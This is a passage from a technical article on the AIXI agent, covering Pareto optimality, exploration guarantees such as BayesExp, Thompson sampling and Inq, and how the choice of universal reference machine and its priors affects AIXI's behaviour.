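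The theorem holds for any class and any positive weights. Shane Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence*, counted it among the strongest known results for a completely general agent. Hutter was more reserved, calling Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. He also proposed balanced Pareto optimality, a more demanding condition that amounts to having the highest Legg–Hutter score.

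### An environment in which the rival loses

To prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, suppose that some policy π is dominated by another policy π̃. Then π̃ has a higher value than π in some environment ρ, so there must be a history that both policies can produce and after which they choose different actions. Let h′ be the shortest such history, with ties broken alphabetically, and let k be the step that follows it. Rewards from step k onward must have some weight, or the two policies would have equal values in ρ, so Γₖ > 0.

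Now construct an environment μ that works as follows:

1. For the first k − 1 steps, μ returns the percepts in h′, whatever the agent does.
2. If the agent's action at step k is π(h′), the reward is 1 at that step and forever after.
3. If the agent takes any other action at step k, the reward is 0 at that step and forever after.

Both policies respond to the percepts in h′ with the same actions, so they earn the same rewards before step k. Then π goes to heaven and its rival goes to hell. The difference in value is

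V(π, μ) − V(π̃, μ) = Γₖ/Γ₁ > 0.

The published proof omits the division by Γ₁, which does not affect the sign. The rival does worse than π in μ, so it does not dominate π. The same argument applies to every other rival, though μ may differ for each. Leike and Hutter call these environments "buddy environments" of π.

The rival's loss in μ can be tiny. With γ = 0.99 and a history on which the policies first differ at step 1,000, it is about 0.00004. The rival may gain 0.9 in each of a million other environments, but this one loss still prevents it from dominating π.

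### An agent that lives for two steps

Suppose an agent acts for two steps, and the rewards at both count equally. At each step it goes left or right and receives a reward of 0 or 1, which is all it observes. Let π be the policy of always going left. The rival policy also goes left first, but goes right at the second step if the first reward was 0.

The rival looks like an improvement because it switches to going right only after going left has given no reward. In an environment ρ where going right always gives a reward of 1 and going left always gives 0, the rival gets a total reward of 1 and π gets 0. The policies first differ after the history "left, reward 0". The buddy environment μ therefore gives a reward of 0 at the first step, then 1 for going left and 0 for going right at the second.

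| Policy | Value in ρ | Value in μ |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0 | 0.5 |
| Left, then right after a reward of 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

This agent has eight deterministic policies, because it needs a first action and a response to each of the two possible rewards. Six environments are enough to make all eight Pareto optimal. One gives a reward of 1 at both steps if the first action is left, and 0 at both steps otherwise. Another does the same for right. The other four fix the first reward at 0 or 1 and then give a reward of 1 for only one of the two second actions. For any two of the eight policies, each does better than the other in at least one of these six environments.

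### Policies that are not computable or act at random

The environment μ is computable even if π is not, because a program for μ needs only the k − 1 percepts in h′ and the single action π(h′), and it can store these in a finite list. Even if nobody knows which action π(h′) is, a program containing it exists. The dogmatic prior theorem, by contrast, requires π to be computable unless the agent's lifetime is finite.

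In his thesis, Leike extended the theorem to policies that choose their actions partly at random. He also showed that the class can be smaller, containing only environments whose probabilities a program can calculate exactly. For random policies, h′ is the shortest history that both policies can produce and after which their action probabilities differ. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so π must take some action α with a higher probability than its rival does. If μ leads to heaven after α and to hell after any other action, the value of π exceeds that of the rival by

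P(h′) · (π(α | h′) − π̃(α | h′)) · Γₖ/Γ₁,

where P(h′) is the probability that a policy acting in μ produces h′. It is the same for both policies because they act alike until then.

This formula requires one change to the published construction. In the thesis, μ ignores all actions before step k, which works for deterministic policies but not for random ones. Suppose there are two equally weighted steps, and both policies flip a fair coin to go left or right at the first. After going left, π takes α with probability 0.6 and its rival with 0.5. After going right, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9. If μ rewards α after either first action, the rival's expected reward is higher by 0.15. If μ instead gives no further reward to an agent that goes right, π's is higher by 0.025. The theorem therefore holds once μ also sends the agent to hell for departing from h′ before step k.

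### Why a better machine does not help

This theorem is independent of the one about dogmatic priors, though the two are easy to confuse because both proofs use an environment that punishes departures from π with hell. A dogmatic prior changes AIXI's behavior by giving that environment a large weight, whereas a buddy environment does not influence any agent's choices, and its weight is irrelevant. If h′ contains a thousand patternless rewards of 0 or 1, an ordinary machine gives μ a weight of around 2^(−1000), yet the rival still fails to dominate π.

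Every universal machine can run every program, so changing the machine changes the weights but leaves the class of environments the same. Even if a well-chosen machine made AIXI act sensibly from its first step, doing nothing would still be Pareto optimal, and so would an AIXI that idles because of a dogmatic prior.

For agents with a finite lifetime, a contrived machine gives a shorter proof of the theorem, though Leike and Hutter do not use it. Under the indifference prior, every policy has the highest possible value in the mixture ξ′. Hutter's theorem then implies that every policy is Pareto optimal. The definition of Pareto optimality does not involve ξ′, so this holds whichever machine the agent uses.

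"Dogmatic" has a different meaning in *Complete Class*, an essay on the foundations of decision theory, which calls a prior "non-dogmatic" if it gives every possible world a positive probability. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is non-dogmatic in this sense, because every universal prior gives every computable environment some weight. Like Hutter, the essay uses this condition to prove that the best policy under such a prior is Pareto optimal, which statisticians call "admissible".

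*Quantum AIXI* (2025) still lists Pareto optimality among AIXI's merits, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* includes it among AIXI's "nice optimality results". AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that does nothing, so this gives no reason to prefer AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) instead relies on AIXI maximizing expected reward averaged over all computable environments. That property distinguishes AIXI from most policies, but it depends on the weights given to the environments and therefore on the machine.

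### Classes in which the criterion rules something out

Pareto optimality can be informative if the class of environments is narrow. Consider the four two-armed bandits in which each arm always gives a reward of 0 or always gives a reward of 1. Suppose a policy has found an arm that gives 1 but then switches to the arm it has never tried. A second policy can act the same way up to the switch and then stay with the first arm forever. It never gets less reward, because 1 is the maximum, and it gets more if the untried arm gives 0. The second policy therefore dominates the first, provided that reward at the step where they first differ has nonzero weight.

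The table shows three policies for the agent that lives for two steps, with left and right now standing for the arms.

| Policy | Neither arm pays | Only right pays | Only left pays | Both pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, then right only after a reward of 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The last policy dominates the other two. Of the eight deterministic policies, only this one and its mirror image, which starts with the right arm, are Pareto optimal in this class. Hutter's theorem therefore restricts what a Bayesian agent can do in this class. If the agent gives each of the four bandits a positive weight, it must follow one of these two policies, whatever the weights are.

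The buddy environment that would keep the policy of always going left from being Pareto dominated is not in this class. It pays 0 for going left at the first step and 1 for going left at the second, but each arm in this class always pays the same amount.

Even a modest extension of the class can remove this dominance. Suppose arms may also pay at random, and in one environment the left arm pays with probability 0.5 and the right arm with probability 0.9. Pulling left and then right has a value of 0.70 there, while switching only after a reward of 0 has a value of 0.60, so the second policy no longer dominates the first.

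*Complete Class* gives another example of a narrow class, with only two possible worlds. A cautious action is worth 2 in both. One bold action is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and the other is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither bold action dominates the cautious one, but flipping a coin between them does, because it is worth 5.5 on average in each world. If we add a third world in which the cautious action is worth 10 and the bold ones are worth nothing, the cautious action becomes Pareto optimal.

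The criterion is also trivial in some classes smaller than the class of all computable environments. As Leike and Hutter point out, μ is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with finitely many states. In a POMDP, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent sees a percept that the state produces but not the state itself. The environment μ needs a starting state, one state for each percept in h′, and one each for heaven and hell, for a total of k + 2, so the buddy environment in the two-step example has four states. Since every buddy environment is a finite-state POMDP, every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all finite-state POMDPs.

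The hidden states matter because, if the next percept could depend only on the latest percept and action, μ could not follow a history in which the same percept and action occur twice but lead to different percepts.

The buddy environments do not need heaven and hell, however. Suppose μ gives reward 1 for π's action at step k and 0 for any other action, and then gives every agent the same reward forever. If γₖ is positive, π still has a higher value than a policy that acts differently at step k, by γₖ/Γ₁. With γ = 0.99 and a difference at the first step, that is 0.01. Excluding environments with permanent punishments would therefore remove the threat behind a dogmatic prior, but would not be enough to make Pareto optimality a useful criterion in so broad a class.

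## Does added exploration free the agent from its reference machine?

Extra exploration frees an agent from its reference machine only in the long run. Several agents that explore more than AIXI eventually act almost as well as possible in every computable environment, whatever machine sets their prior. But the machine still affects how long this takes, and these agents try actions that may destroy them. AIXI has no such guarantee, whichever machine it uses.

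### Why AIXI stops exploring with every machine

Orseau published this result in 2010, in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, and Leike gives a version of the proof. The proof uses an environment μ with two actions. Staying gives a reward of 1/2. Leaving sends the agent down a corridor without reward that eventually leads back to the start. The corridor is longer the later the agent enters it. An agent that enters at step t comes out when no more than 1/t of the discount weight remains. With γ = 0.99, the corridor takes 688 steps if the agent enters at step 1,000 and 1,375 steps if it enters at step 1,000,000.

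Suppose AIXI entered the corridor infinitely often.

1. Each time it entered, at some step t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t.
2. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's estimate of its own value approaches the true value. At the moments of entry, the estimate would therefore approach 0.
3. μ predicts every percept with certainty, so its weight never falls below its starting weight w(μ). Staying forever is worth 1/2 in μ, so AIXI always expects at least w(μ)/2.
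4. The estimate cannot approach 0 and also stay above w(μ)/2. AIXI therefore enters the corridor only finitely often.

Let t₀ be a step after AIXI's last visit, and let ν be an environment that matches μ until t₀, after which leaving leads to heaven. AIXI never leaves after t₀ in μ, and it sees the same percepts in ν, so it never leaves there either. It earns 1/2 per step in ν, while the best policy earns 1.

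The proof's only assumption about the prior is that w(μ) is positive. A different machine changes w(μ) and t₀, but the agent then fails in some other environment ν. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Unlike the dogmatic prior, it involves no imaginary hell. AIXI stops exploring the corridor because it has never found a reward there, and even a well-chosen machine cannot make it keep checking forever whether the world has changed.

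*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves a weaker guarantee for Bayesian agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. If their hypotheses include the truth, their policies converge to approximate best responses to their own beliefs. An agent that stays in ν forever can meet that standard, because it believes that leaving is not worthwhile.

### How much exploration the optimum requires

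To approach the best possible value in every environment, an agent must never stop exploring, and each exploration must last long enough. Leike illustrates this with a safe action that gives a small reward at each step and a long path to a better reward, which may open at any time. The agent can find out whether the path has opened only by walking all of it, and the path is as long as the agent's effective horizon. If the agent ever gives up for good, it misses the better reward in some world where the path opens later.

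These trips cost reward, so the literature distinguishes several versions of asymptotic optimality. All of them concern the gap between the best possible value and the agent's value:

- In the strong version, the gap approaches 0 with probability 1.
- In the weak version, the gap's average over time approaches 0 with probability 1.
- In the version "in mean", the expected gap approaches 0.

An agent can keep exploring in ways that lose reward forever and still be weakly asymptotically optimal if the fraction of time it spends doing so tends to zero, or asymptotically optimal in mean if the probability that it is doing so at a given time step tends to zero as time goes on.

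In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can satisfy the strong version, and that an incomputable agent satisfies the weak one for some discount functions. Leike stresses that their negative results hold only for deterministic policies. If the path never opens, a deterministic agent loses value at the start of every trip, and these losses do not shrink to 0. An agent that acts at random can set out with probability 1/t at step t. This probability falls to 0, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with independent draws the agent almost surely sets out infinitely often.

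### Agents that keep exploring

Tor Lattimore introduced BayesExp in his 2013 thesis. The agent alternates between following AIXI's policy and exploring in bursts. Before each decision, it calculates how much it could expect to learn within its effective horizon about which environment it is in. If that amount exceeds a threshold εₜ, it spends the whole horizon on the most informative policy. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold shrinks toward 0 over time, so eventually even slight uncertainty triggers a burst.

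BayesExp measures information about the environment rather than surprise. An agent that sought unpredictable percepts could watch a screen of random noise forever without learning anything.

BayesExp is asymptotically optimal in the weak sense if its horizon never shrinks and the horizon's length divided by εₜ grows more slowly than t. When the prior's total uncertainty is finite, the second condition ensures that the share of time spent exploring becomes negligible. Each burst of exploration is expected to remove more than εₜ of that uncertainty, so the number of bursts up to step t is at most proportional to 1/εₜ, and the total time spent exploring is at most proportional to the horizon's length divided by εₜ. For example, if γ = 0.99 and εₜ = t^(−1/3), then at step 1,000,000 the horizon is 459 steps and εₜ is 0.01, so the ratio is 45,900, or about 4.6% of t. At step 1,000,000,000, it is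 about 0.07% of t.

The horizon can also grow too fast. With discount weights γₜ = 1/t², 99% of the remaining weight is spread over about 99 times as many steps as the agent has already taken. A single burst of exploration then lasts longer than the agent's entire history, and no deterministic policy can satisfy even the weak version.

An agent using Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options, explores by drawing one environment at random according to its current weights. It follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, then draws again. Leike proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, with no condition on how fast the horizon grows.

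The idea is easiest to see when all environments are deterministic. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it receives less than predicted and discards that environment. An environment that predicts too little may survive, since its predictions may be correct along the policy that is optimal for it. But the real environment always keeps some weight, so the agent sometimes draws it, earns more than the pessimistic environment predicted, and discards that one too. When rewards are random, a low reward may be due to chance rather than a wrong hypothesis, so Leike's full proof instead uses a statistical distance between the environments' predictions.

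Thompson sampling does not satisfy the strong version, because it commits to a hypothesis for several steps. In Leike's counterexample, reaching the place where a path might open takes two steps without reward. After one step, an agent that knew the path was closed would turn back, but Thompson sampling goes on. Its value at that moment is (γ − γ²)/2 below the optimum, or about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. This small loss recurs infinitely often without shrinking.

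From 2012 on, Peter Sunehag and Hutter developed optimism as another route to asymptotic optimality. An optimistic agent acts on the most favorable hypothesis that its experience has not ruled out. In the simplest case, with ten deterministic environments, it can be wrong at most nine times, because each contradiction removes a hypothesis. The agent does not use the weights, so a heavily weighted threat of hell does not deter it. But for any given action, some computable environment fits the past and rewards that action with heaven. An optimistic agent therefore has to start with a limited set of hypotheses and extend it, and the order in which it adds hypotheses is a new arbitrary choice.

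In 2019, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Hutter showed that an agent can achieve the strong version. Their paper *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* presents Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. The more Inq expects an exploratory action to reduce its uncertainty about the environment, the more likely it is to explore. With a bounded horizon, its value approaches the best possible value with probability 1 in every computable environment, including those that respond at random. This does not contradict the 2011 theorem, because Inq decides partly by chance.

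| Agent | What approaches the optimum | Main condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | The average value over time | It grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | The expected value at each step | None |
| Inq | The value itself | It is bounded |

### How long a bad machine can delay them

These three guarantees hold for every universal prior, since they require only that the real environment have positive weight. They do not limit how long the agent's value takes to come close to the optimum. Leike writes that in general environments this time has no bound that is polynomial in the required precision and confidence.

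The delay can be long under a dogmatic prior for idling. Suppose the prior's reference machine runs the old programs only on inputs that begin with 20 zeros. The old mixture then has a 2^(−20) share of the total weight, or about one in a million, for as long as the agent idles.

AIXI may idle forever on this machine unless poor rewards lead it to act. A Thompson sampling agent draws the threatening environment nearly every time, and the best policy in that environment is to idle. It takes about a million draws on average to get a different environment. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of at most 1%, the agent follows the policy for each draw for at least 459 steps, so on average it idles for at least 480 million steps.

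BayesExp can take longer. If the agent has nothing else left to learn, trying another action would only show whether the threat is real. The agent is already almost certain that it is, so the expected information gain is about 0.00002 bits. With the threshold εₜ = t^(−1/3), this gain is too small to trigger a burst of exploration until after step 10^14. With a milder dogmatic prior that gives the old mixture a share of 0.091, the expected gain is about 0.44 bits, which exceeds the threshold at step 12.

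### Why these agents walk into traps

An asymptotically optimal agent must eventually try even dangerous actions. Suppose an agent earns 0.9 per step in an environment with a red button that leads to hell. A twin environment is identical except that the button leads to heaven. The agent receives the same percepts in both until it presses the button, so the probability p that it never presses it is also the same in both. If p were positive, then with probability p the agent's value in the twin environment would stay 0.1 below the optimum forever, which contradicts all three versions of asymptotic optimality. The agent therefore presses the button with probability 1, even in the environment where it leads to hell.

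Evidence does not change this conclusion. The agent may have watched a thousand similar buttons destroy whoever pressed them, but the class of computable environments still contains one in which the next button is different. AIXI with a sensible prior would use the evidence and leave the button alone, which would be the wrong decision in the environment where the button is different.

Asymptotic optimality compares policies only from the agent's current situation onward, so it doesn't count damage already done. Once the agent is in hell, every policy has value 0, so the gap is 0 and the agent counts as optimal. An agent that enters hell at its first step therefore meets even strong asymptotic optimality in that environment.

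Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied this problem in a later paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021). They proved that, under an assumption about the true environment, any agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Much research on reinforcement learning avoids the issue by assuming that the environment is ergodic. They argue that this assumption may have misdirected research on safe exploration.

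A proposed agent named Mentee explores with a mentor's help and aims only to approach the mentor's performance. It is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. In a simple environment with permanent dangers and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its guarantee is weaker than theirs, because Mentee may never find the best policy if its mentor doesn't.

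### Where mistakes can be repaired

Regret measures the reward an agent loses over its whole history, including any traps it entered. Over the first m steps, the regret of a policy π in an environment μ is

R(m) = max E[r₁ + … + rₘ] − E[r₁ + … + rₘ],

where the first term is the highest expected total that any policy achieves in μ, and the second is the expected total for π. There is no discounting. Regret is sublinear if R(m)/m approaches 0, so that the average loss per step disappears.

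No agent has sublinear regret in every environment. In Hutter's pair of environments with heaven and hell swapped, any deterministic policy has a regret of m in one of the two. Even an agent that knows its environment can have linear regret if it discounts future rewards. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 for 100 steps and then 0 forever, while the other gives 0.5 forever. With γ = 0.99, the first has a normalized discounted value of 0.63 and the second 0.5, so the optimal discounted policy takes the first. That policy's regret after m steps is 0.5m − 100 once m exceeds 200.

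Leike therefore assumes that the environment is recoverable. In such an environment, an agent can follow the worst possible policy until step t, then switch to the optimal one, and the expected value it loses from then on, compared with having acted optimally all along, vanishes as t grows. Leike proved that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment if the discount weights are positive and never increase and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The theorem applies to Thompson sampling with any universal prior.

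Thompson sampling has an advantage over AIXI because its guarantee requires only the real environment to be recoverable, whereas Hutter's guarantee for Bayesian agents requires every environment they consider to be ergodic.

Whether an environment is recoverable depends partly on the discount function. Suppose repairing a mistake always takes 100 steps without reward. The table shows how much of the remaining discount weight falls on those steps.

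| Age of the agent in steps | With γ = 0.99 | With γₜ = e^(−√t)/√t |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 4.9% |
| 100,000,000 | 63% | 0.5% |

With geometric discounting, the value lost to the repair never shrinks, so the environment does not count as recoverable. With the other discount function, the agent's horizon keeps growing, but slowly enough for the theorem to apply.

Even where nothing is dangerous, exploration can lose more reward than it gains within the period the agent cares about. Leike gives an example with 1,001 slot-machine arms. The agent knows that the first arm always gives 0.995, one of the others always gives 1, and the remaining 999 give nothing. With γ = 0.99, a Bayesian agent that weights the 1,000 possibilities equally pulls the first arm forever, because searching for an extra 0.005 per step is not worth the lost rewards.

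Thompson sampling never pulls the first arm while it searches, since that arm is not the best one in any of the possible bandits. Even if it draws again after each failure, it tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the right one. Over the first 1,000 steps, it loses about 500 in total reward, while the Bayesian agent loses 5. But the Bayesian agent's losses keep growing and reach 500 at step 100,000, after which Thompson sampling is ahead. Thompson sampling is better by the standard of sublinear regret, but at the start an agent with γ = 0.99 gives practically no weight to rewards 100,000 steps away.

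### A supervised learning phase

Another proposal is to have people explore on the agent's behalf. Armstrong's LessWrong post about Heaven and Hell led Vanessa Kosoy and Wei Dai to debate this. Dai, who had earlier written *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, was the commenter who proposed the agent that keeps printing "I am stupid".

Kosoy thought it was a mistake to look for the one correct prior and suggested a phase of pure learning instead. An operator would override the agent's controls and force it to produce various outputs, so it could discover that departing from its dogma does not lead to hell. Given enough time, all universal priors should then lead to the same result, though Kosoy conceded that a ridiculous prior would take extremely long to correct.

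Dai asked how the operator would know when the agent had explored enough. A prior might give a large weight to a world that is indistinguishable from ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No operator could safely show the agent that this is false. In Dai's view, an agent with a good prior explores sensibly without being forced, and forced exploration cannot repair a bad prior. It would help only with priors that reliably become good after a certain amount of training, and Dai knew of no proposal for such a prior. Kosoy replied that even with the right prior, an agent with limited computing power could not at first work out everything the prior implies, so it would still need to learn.

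Armstrong hoped for a way to establish the minimum rate of exploration an agent needs. Dai objected that the right amount of exploration depends on the prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all observations, and an experiment could distinguish them but would destroy the universe if the first were true. Whether the agent should run it depends on how probable the first theory is, which a fixed rate of exploration does not account for.

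The threat in the original dogmatic construction punishes every departure, so one forced departure that brings a reward refutes it. But someone who knows that training will last T steps can build a machine whose threat applies only to departures after step T. Throughout training, the environment with this delayed threat makes the same predictions as the old mixture, whatever the operator does, so it keeps its weight. No fixed length of training is therefore enough for every machine.

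For any one machine, longer training helps against threats of this kind. Their weights have a finite sum, so the total weight of those that begin only after step T shrinks toward zero as T grows, while the real environment keeps a positive weight. Kosoy's claim is therefore plausible for consequences that an operator can demonstrate safely. It fails in the sun example because longer training provides no evidence about an action that nobody dares to take.

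A theorem in Leike's thesis bears on Dai's question about when to stop exploring. A Bayesian agent becomes asymptotically optimal along a history produced by a sufficiently exploratory policy. This suggests exploring first and then switching to AIXI's policy, but the right time to switch depends on how close the agent's value is to the optimal value in the real environment, which the agent can't check without knowing that environment.

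Kosoy's later paper *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) develops a formal alternative to a fixed training phase. The agent usually acts on its own but can occasionally hand a decision to an external advisor. Kosoy proved a regret bound for a variant of Thompson sampling that also decides when to delegate, without assuming that the environment is free of traps. The bound covers Markov decision processes with finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, which is far from AIXI's class of all computable environments.

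## Do contrived machines count against AIXI itself?

The contrived machines refute the claim that AIXI is optimal whatever reference machine it uses. They do not show that AIXI would behave badly with an ordinary machine, though nobody has proved that it would behave well. Some of the harmful machines are very close to ordinary ones, measured by compiler length, which makes them harder to dismiss.

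### How far away the contrived machines are

Each contrived machine U′ has two compiler lengths relative to an ordinary machine U. One is the number of extra bits U′ needs to run U's programs, and the other is the number U needs to run those of U′. Leike and Hutter gave upper bounds on both lengths for the indifference and dogmatic priors, and Leike added bounds for the Gödel prior.

| Prior | Extra bits for U′ to run U's programs | Extra bits for U to run the programs of U′ |
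|---|---|---|
| Indifference, for a lifetime of m steps | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic, for policy π and threshold ε | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |
| Gödel | 0 | K(U) + K(PA) + a constant |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and K(PA) is the length of a description of Peano arithmetic.

For the dogmatic prior, the middle column depends only on ε, the expected reward below which AIXI may abandon its policy. Ten bits are enough for an ε of 1/1024, and 20 bits for an ε of about one in a million. These figures match the weights in Leike's thesis, and the 2015 mixture needs one more bit.

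The policy accounts for most of the bits in the last column. A simple code for whole numbers uses 2⌊log₂ n⌋ + 1 bits for the number n, so specifying an ε of 2^(−10) takes only about 7 bits, enough to encode the exponent 10. A program for idling is also very short. If a program for passable chess is a kilobyte long, the machine that enforces it needs about 8,000 more bits, nearly all of them for the chess program.

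Making AIXI follow π for the first k steps in every environment, however poor the rewards, requires a smaller ε. For every j up to k, ε must be less than the weight of the environment that copies the old mixture for j steps and then turns into heaven. A program for such an environment consists of a fixed part and the number j. With the same code, j takes at most 17 bits if k is 459 and at most 39 bits if k is a million. Extending the enforced idling from 459 steps to a million therefore adds only about 22 bits to the compiler.

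The indifference prior is much further from an ordinary machine, because its compiler needs one bit for every step of the agent's life. A cleverer design could not make the compiler much shorter. Suppose the agent has two actions, and under U′ neither affects its percepts for m steps. Consider an environment that shows the agent its own latest action, and let w be its weight on U. If U′ can run U's programs with n extra bits, then for any sequence of m actions, U′ gives the observations that copy them a probability of at least 2^(−n) · w. Since the actions have no effect, each of the 2^m sequences of observations has at least this probability whatever the agent does. The probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so n is at least m − log₂(1/w). With a 20-bit program for this environment, indifference over 200 steps requires a compiler of at least 180 bits.

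If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the Gödel machine produces the same output as U for every input, so its distance from U is zero. In that case U also needs no extra bits to imitate it, and the bound in the last column is higher than necessary. Compiler length doesn't distinguish this machine from U because only its description is peculiar.

### Admitting only machines with short compilers

Leike and Hutter discuss a rule that would admit only machines with short compilers. Hutter's 2005 book suggested that a standard machine should be able to run the chosen machine's programs with few extra bits. One could also require the chosen machine to run the standard machine's programs with few extra bits. Together, the two conditions are meant to rule out machines on which complicated, unusual environments have very short programs.

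Suppose the limit on compiler length is 1,000 bits in each direction. Each compiler on the standard machine imitates only one machine, so at most 2^1001 machines are admissible. An agent that lives for ten steps, with two actions and two percepts, has 2^1023 possible policies, so fewer than one in four million of them could be the only optimal policy on an admissible machine. The limit on compilers that imitate the standard machine excludes indifference priors for lifetimes much longer than 1,000 steps.

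A machine that enforces idling can easily pass both conditions, since its policy is simple and its threat needs only a short prefix. Suppose an agent expects 0.2 per step from idling and nearly 1 from the best alternative. If the compiler is two bits long, the old mixture keeps a quarter of the weight, so the alternative is still worth nearly 0.25 and the agent takes it. If the compiler is three bits long, the alternative is worth at most 0.125 and the agent idles. A limit of two bits would therefore stop this threat, but it would also exclude almost every ordinary language, because even an interpreter for a minimal language such as BF usually takes hundreds of bits.

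The rule also needs a standard machine, and Leike and Hutter point out that it only replaces one choice of machine with another. If someone makes the idling machine U′ the standard, U′ passes with a compiler of zero bits. The two compiler lengths between U′ and the ordinary machine U then swap roles, so any limit that admitted U′ when U was the standard now admits U. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer either machine.

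In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller tried to rank machines without choosing a standard. His example is a machine that prints one particular string of a million coin tosses if its input is 0 and, if the input starts with 1, passes the rest to a simple machine. The contrived machine can imitate the simple one with one extra bit, but the simple one needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. Müller proposed that unnatural machines are generally the ones that are hard to imitate.

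To turn this into weights, Müller considered a random walk among universal machines. At each step the current machine reads a random bit, and the walk moves to whichever machine the current one imitates from then on. If the walk had a stationary distribution, each machine's natural weight would be the long-run share of time the walk spent there. He proved that no stationary distribution exists over all machines. There is an endless sequence of machines in which each imitates the next with a probability so close to 1 that the walk may never leave it.

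Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. But renaming all the outputs gives another set that is just as good, and Müller argues that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will leave this ambiguity. For AIXI, a renaming could swap rewards 0 and 1, which would turn a short program for hell into an equally short program for heaven. Even if Müller's idea had worked, it might not have penalized a simple dogma much, because imitating a machine that enforces idling takes few extra bits.

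### Does the fault lie with the prior?

When Armstrong's Heaven and Hell example appeared in 2015, some readers replied that it was already known that a bad prior leads to bad decisions. In their view, AIXI still does what it is defined to do, which is maximize expected reward under its prior. Every intelligent agent needs a prior, they argued, so any agent could have a bad one. One reader compared the result to David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, according to which an algorithm that does well on one class of problems does worse on the others.

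This is a good defence of AIXI's reasoning, but it gives up Hutter's claim in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is "completely and essentially uniquely defined". He contrasted AIXI with Bayesian statistics, which he called incomplete because it leaves open the choice of prior. If the choice of machine is also open, AIXI is incomplete in the same way.

The defence also overlooks how differently a bad prior affects predictors and agents. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) distinguishes "natural" machines from "gruesome" ones. After a long run of zeros, a prior based on a natural machine assigns a higher probability to another zero, while one based on a gruesome machine may assign a higher probability to a switch to ones. Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that its priors all converge as data accumulate. Neth objects that computable approximations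 do not always converge, so defenders must give up either the guarantee of convergence or the hope of using the method.

The reply fails for AIXI even with unlimited computing power, because two versions with different universal machines can both stay idle, observe the same history, and still disagree forever about an action neither has tried.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory but "may still serve as a gold standard for AI". These claims are compatible because, for any given machine, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under that machine's prior, so AIXI can serve as the standard for that prior. A different machine gives a different standard, by which the first AIXI may do almost as badly as possible. Leike writes that the theory remains relative until someone finds new arguments for AIXI's optimality, and that his results seriously challenge Hutter's expectation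 that AIXI would be universally optimal.

Wei Dai had concluded that a prior must be more than universal, and wanted to find the right one. Dai thought that there might be no single correct prior for everyone, but that one might still be right for a particular person and could be built into an AI. Another participant denied that any prior is correct and proposed judging priors by the probability they give to the actual world. That standard suits a predictor, but it cannot detect a dogmatic prior, because such a prior gives an obedient agent's percepts almost exactly the same probability as the old mixture does.

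Another difficulty, which Vanessa Kosoy pointed out, is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behavior, because an agent's choices depend on the probability of each world multiplied by how much the agent values what happens there. Suppose a dogmatic agent considers the threatening environment ten times as probable as the old mixture. An agent that considers them equally probable but counts rewards in the threatening environment ten times as much makes the same choices. The difference matters for AIXI, because its definition fixes the value of rewards. But anyone trying to infer the right prior from a person's behavior would first have to know what that person values.

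### Would an ordinary programming language be safe?

One participant in the same discussion expected that any ordinary language, such as C++, would avoid the problem as long as nobody added anything strange. Another agreed that AIXI would probably run into trouble only with a language designed to cause it. Both acknowledged that they had no proof.

There is a reasonable argument for their view. On an ordinary machine, the program for a threat has to describe the policy, check the agent's actions against it and switch to reward 0 after a departure. This makes it longer than a program for the same world without the threat. A nearly identical program switches to reward 1 instead. If the two programs are equally probable, the expected reward for departing from the policy, averaged over them, is 1/2, which is better than the 0.2 from idling.

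A small difference in program length can upset this balance, though. If the program for the threat is three bits shorter than the program for the promise, the threat is eight times as probable. The pair then gives departure an expected reward of 1/9 (about 0.11), and idling looks better. Ordinary programming languages might well have a bias this large, because a program that crashes or stops producing output yields no further reward, as in hell, and heaven is harder to produce by accident. An agent that has idled for a long time has ruled out the programs that would have crashed by then as a result of idling, but not those that would crash after some other action.

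Settling the matter would require adding up the weights of all the environments that punish an untried action and of all those that reward it. Nobody has done this for any ordinary programming language. Legg and Veness's tests with several versions of BF did not examine AIXI's own prior.

For any choice of language, AIXI does badly in some environments, so an adversary that could compute its choices could always defeat it. One participant thought this made the situation worse, but Hutter's pair of environments with heaven and hell swapped shows that every deterministic agent has the same weakness. The narrower objection to AIXI is that a poor choice of language can make it fail in environments that reward sensible behavior.

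### Averaging over machines

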